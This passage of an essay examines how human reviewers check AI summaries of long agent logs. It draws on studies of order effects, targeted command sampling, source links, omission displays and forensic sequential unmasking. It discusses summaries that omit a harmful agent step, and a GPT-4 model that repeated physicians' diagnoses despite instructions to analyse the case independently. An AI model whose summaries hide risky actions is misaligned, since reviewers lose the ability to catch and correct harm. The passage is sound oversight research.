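Choosing sceptical reviewers would not solve the problem either, because even the more sceptical auditors in Koch and colleagues' study showed some recency effect. An organisation also cannot rely on seniority instead of testing reviewers for scepticism, because partners did not score significantly higher than junior staff on the parts of the scepticism test that concern evidence.

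### Some of the record before the summary

Of these methods, showing the source first has the most direct support from an experiment on AI summaries. Reading the source first weakens the summary's influence and gives people something to compare it with. When the reviews and the summary disagreed, the reviews changed shoppers' attitudes in 78% of cases and the summary changed them in 54%. Wang and colleagues suggest that shopping sites could place the summary after several reviews.

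Four reviews take a minute to read, but a log of 3,000 steps takes far longer, and an organisation that made reviewers read it all would have little use for a summary. Reviewers could read a random sample of the log instead, but it would rarely include a single bad step. A random sample of 30 steps, for example, has a 1% chance of including step 1,500. Most samples would look routine, so reading one first might even make the reviewer more inclined to trust a reassuring summary.

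A targeted sample should work better. A simple program could search the log for every command that deletes or overwrites data, sends something outside the company or changes who has access, and show those steps first. The program would miss harmful actions that use unexpected commands, but its selection would not depend on a step's position in the log or on whether the summariser rated it as important.

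### An opinion before the summary

Reviewers can also record their own opinion before they see what the AI has written. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's findings along with the X-ray. The other group had to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings and could then revise it.

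Radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a diagnosis first did not slow them down. Radiologists who saw the AI's findings immediately were only marginally more accurate, even though the AI outperformed the radiologists, because they also followed its mistakes. The timing made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

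*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sequences in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who had the AI's analysis from the start scored 85% on written cases, and those who answered first scored 82%. The overall difference was not significant, but the first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it usually helped, which would not be true of a summary that omits the most important fact.

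The trial also showed that a physician's opinion can influence the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in a sample of 58 cases, its analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. An organisation that collects a reviewer's first opinion should therefore keep it out of the summariser's input, because the summary may otherwise repeat the reviewer's own view in more detail.

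People also seem less likely to change a first opinion when they are more confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 answers from 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58, after allowing for which answers were correct. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident and a 25% chance if they were two points more confident. The researchers did not vary confidence experimentally, so it may not be the cause, but a form that pushes reviewers towards a firm early verdict could make them slower to accept a summary's bad news.

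A first opinion could also have the opposite effect and give later evidence more influence, as in the evaluation bias from the Polish experiment. The mock trial about the safe found neither effect. The researchers had predicted that an early leaning would make the first impression stick, but according to Temple Law School, the results strongly contradicted this.

Differences in what people read after giving their first opinion may explain part of this conflict. The radiologists had already examined the whole X-ray, so the AI's findings were advice about evidence they had seen, and they mostly ignored it. The Polish participants received the other half of the case, which was new to them. A reviewer who has read the log resembles the radiologists, while one who has seen only a sample is more like the Polish participants and could overreact to the summary. This can't be the full explanation,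 because participants in the mock trial also received new evidence.

Reviewers could avoid the problem by writing down questions instead of a verdict. Before opening the summary of the database job, a reviewer might note that lost customer records, an untested backup or unapproved access would each be a reason to reject it. The reviewer would then have no early opinion to defend or overcorrect, and checking the summary against the list might expose an omission. This suggestion has not been tested.

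### Links from each claim to the record

Links let a reviewer check a vague item wherever it appears in a summary, though they don't change the order. A reader who doubts the phrase "cleaned up the data" can follow the link to step 1,500 and see what the agent did. In a study with eight participants, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that when source passages were missing or inadequate, people often resorted to keyword search, which finds only what the reader thinks to look for. One participant said that highlighting the relevant sentences within a long passage helped a lot.

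A link can't lead to something the summary leaves out, so some designs also show what is missing. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, built a system that spreads the source documents across a two-dimensional canvas. In one layout, documents about similar subjects sit close together, and each summary sentence appears at the weighted average position of the documents that support it. In their example, the sentences appear near documents on global infrastructure, while a cluster about dark matter and high-speed engines has none nearby, so a reader can quickly see that the summary left out that cluster.

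The averaging can also mislead readers. A sentence that draws equally on documents at the far left and far right will appear in the middle, perhaps beside documents it doesn't use. A reader might assume that the summary covers those documents.

Their other layout places documents according to how closely they match the summary and which part of it they support. In a user study, people checked more accurately and with less effort using either layout than using an ordinary list, although all three versions had the same links. The layout based on the summary gave the best overall balance of accuracy, speed, confidence and effort. But it places the closest matches nearest the summary, so a document left out of the summary will tend to end up farthest away. An overseer worried about omissions may be better off with the map of subjects.

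*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) answers questions about research papers and gives a written list of what each answer omits. It first extracts every claim from the papers, then picks out the ones relevant to the question and compares them with the answer. Relevant claims missing from the answer appear on red cards, and a bar shows how many the answer includes. The 26 researchers who tried the system trusted the AI's output less than when they used a simpler version with links to source sentences, but they did not edit it differently.

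This result is discouraging because a warning offers no protection unless it changes what reviewers do. The task may partly explain it, since editing a text is different from deciding whether to approve work. A list of omissions also depends on what another model rates as relevant. The system rates relevance using the reader's question, and a reviewer of an agent's log may not have a question.

### A fixed order of disclosure

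Forensic laboratories use a stricter method, linear sequential unmasking, which fixes the order in which an examiner receives information. Dror (2015) set it out in *Context Management Toolbox*. A fingerprint examiner first studies the print from the crime scene and records its distinctive features, and only then sees the suspect's print. An examiner who saw the suspect's print first might find matching features in a blurred mark because they expected to. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the method also limits how far examiners can later change their first analysis and requires them to document any changes.

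According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because it had misidentified a man named Mayfield. Official investigators found circular reasoning of this kind in that case. In an expanded version of the method, which covers all the information in a case, examiners start with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, offer a tool for applying it to real cases.

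These criteria don't always produce a single order. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in a fictional abuse case. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Otgaar and colleagues think the method favours the recording because it is the original evidence, but some psychologists feared that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

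For an agent's log, the order is a little easier to choose. A reviewer could start with the instructions and the targeted list of commands, make notes, and then read the summary. Any overall verdict from the model, such as "low risk", would come last, since it contains the least evidence and may have the most influence. The reasoning comes from forensic science, where the main aim is to stop one piece of information from distorting how an examiner reads another. The forensic research doesn't show that this sequence would reduce recency effects, and putting the verdict last could give it extra weight.

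An organisation can always show reviewers the commands first, then the summary, then the verdict, and still counterbalance by varying the order of items within the summary. Measuring how much each stage influences reviewers is harder. Asking for their opinion after every stage would reveal it, but would also turn one final judgement into a series of step-by-step judgements. The organisation could ask for these extra opinions in a random tenth of cases and compare the final decisions with those in the rest to see whether asking changes them.
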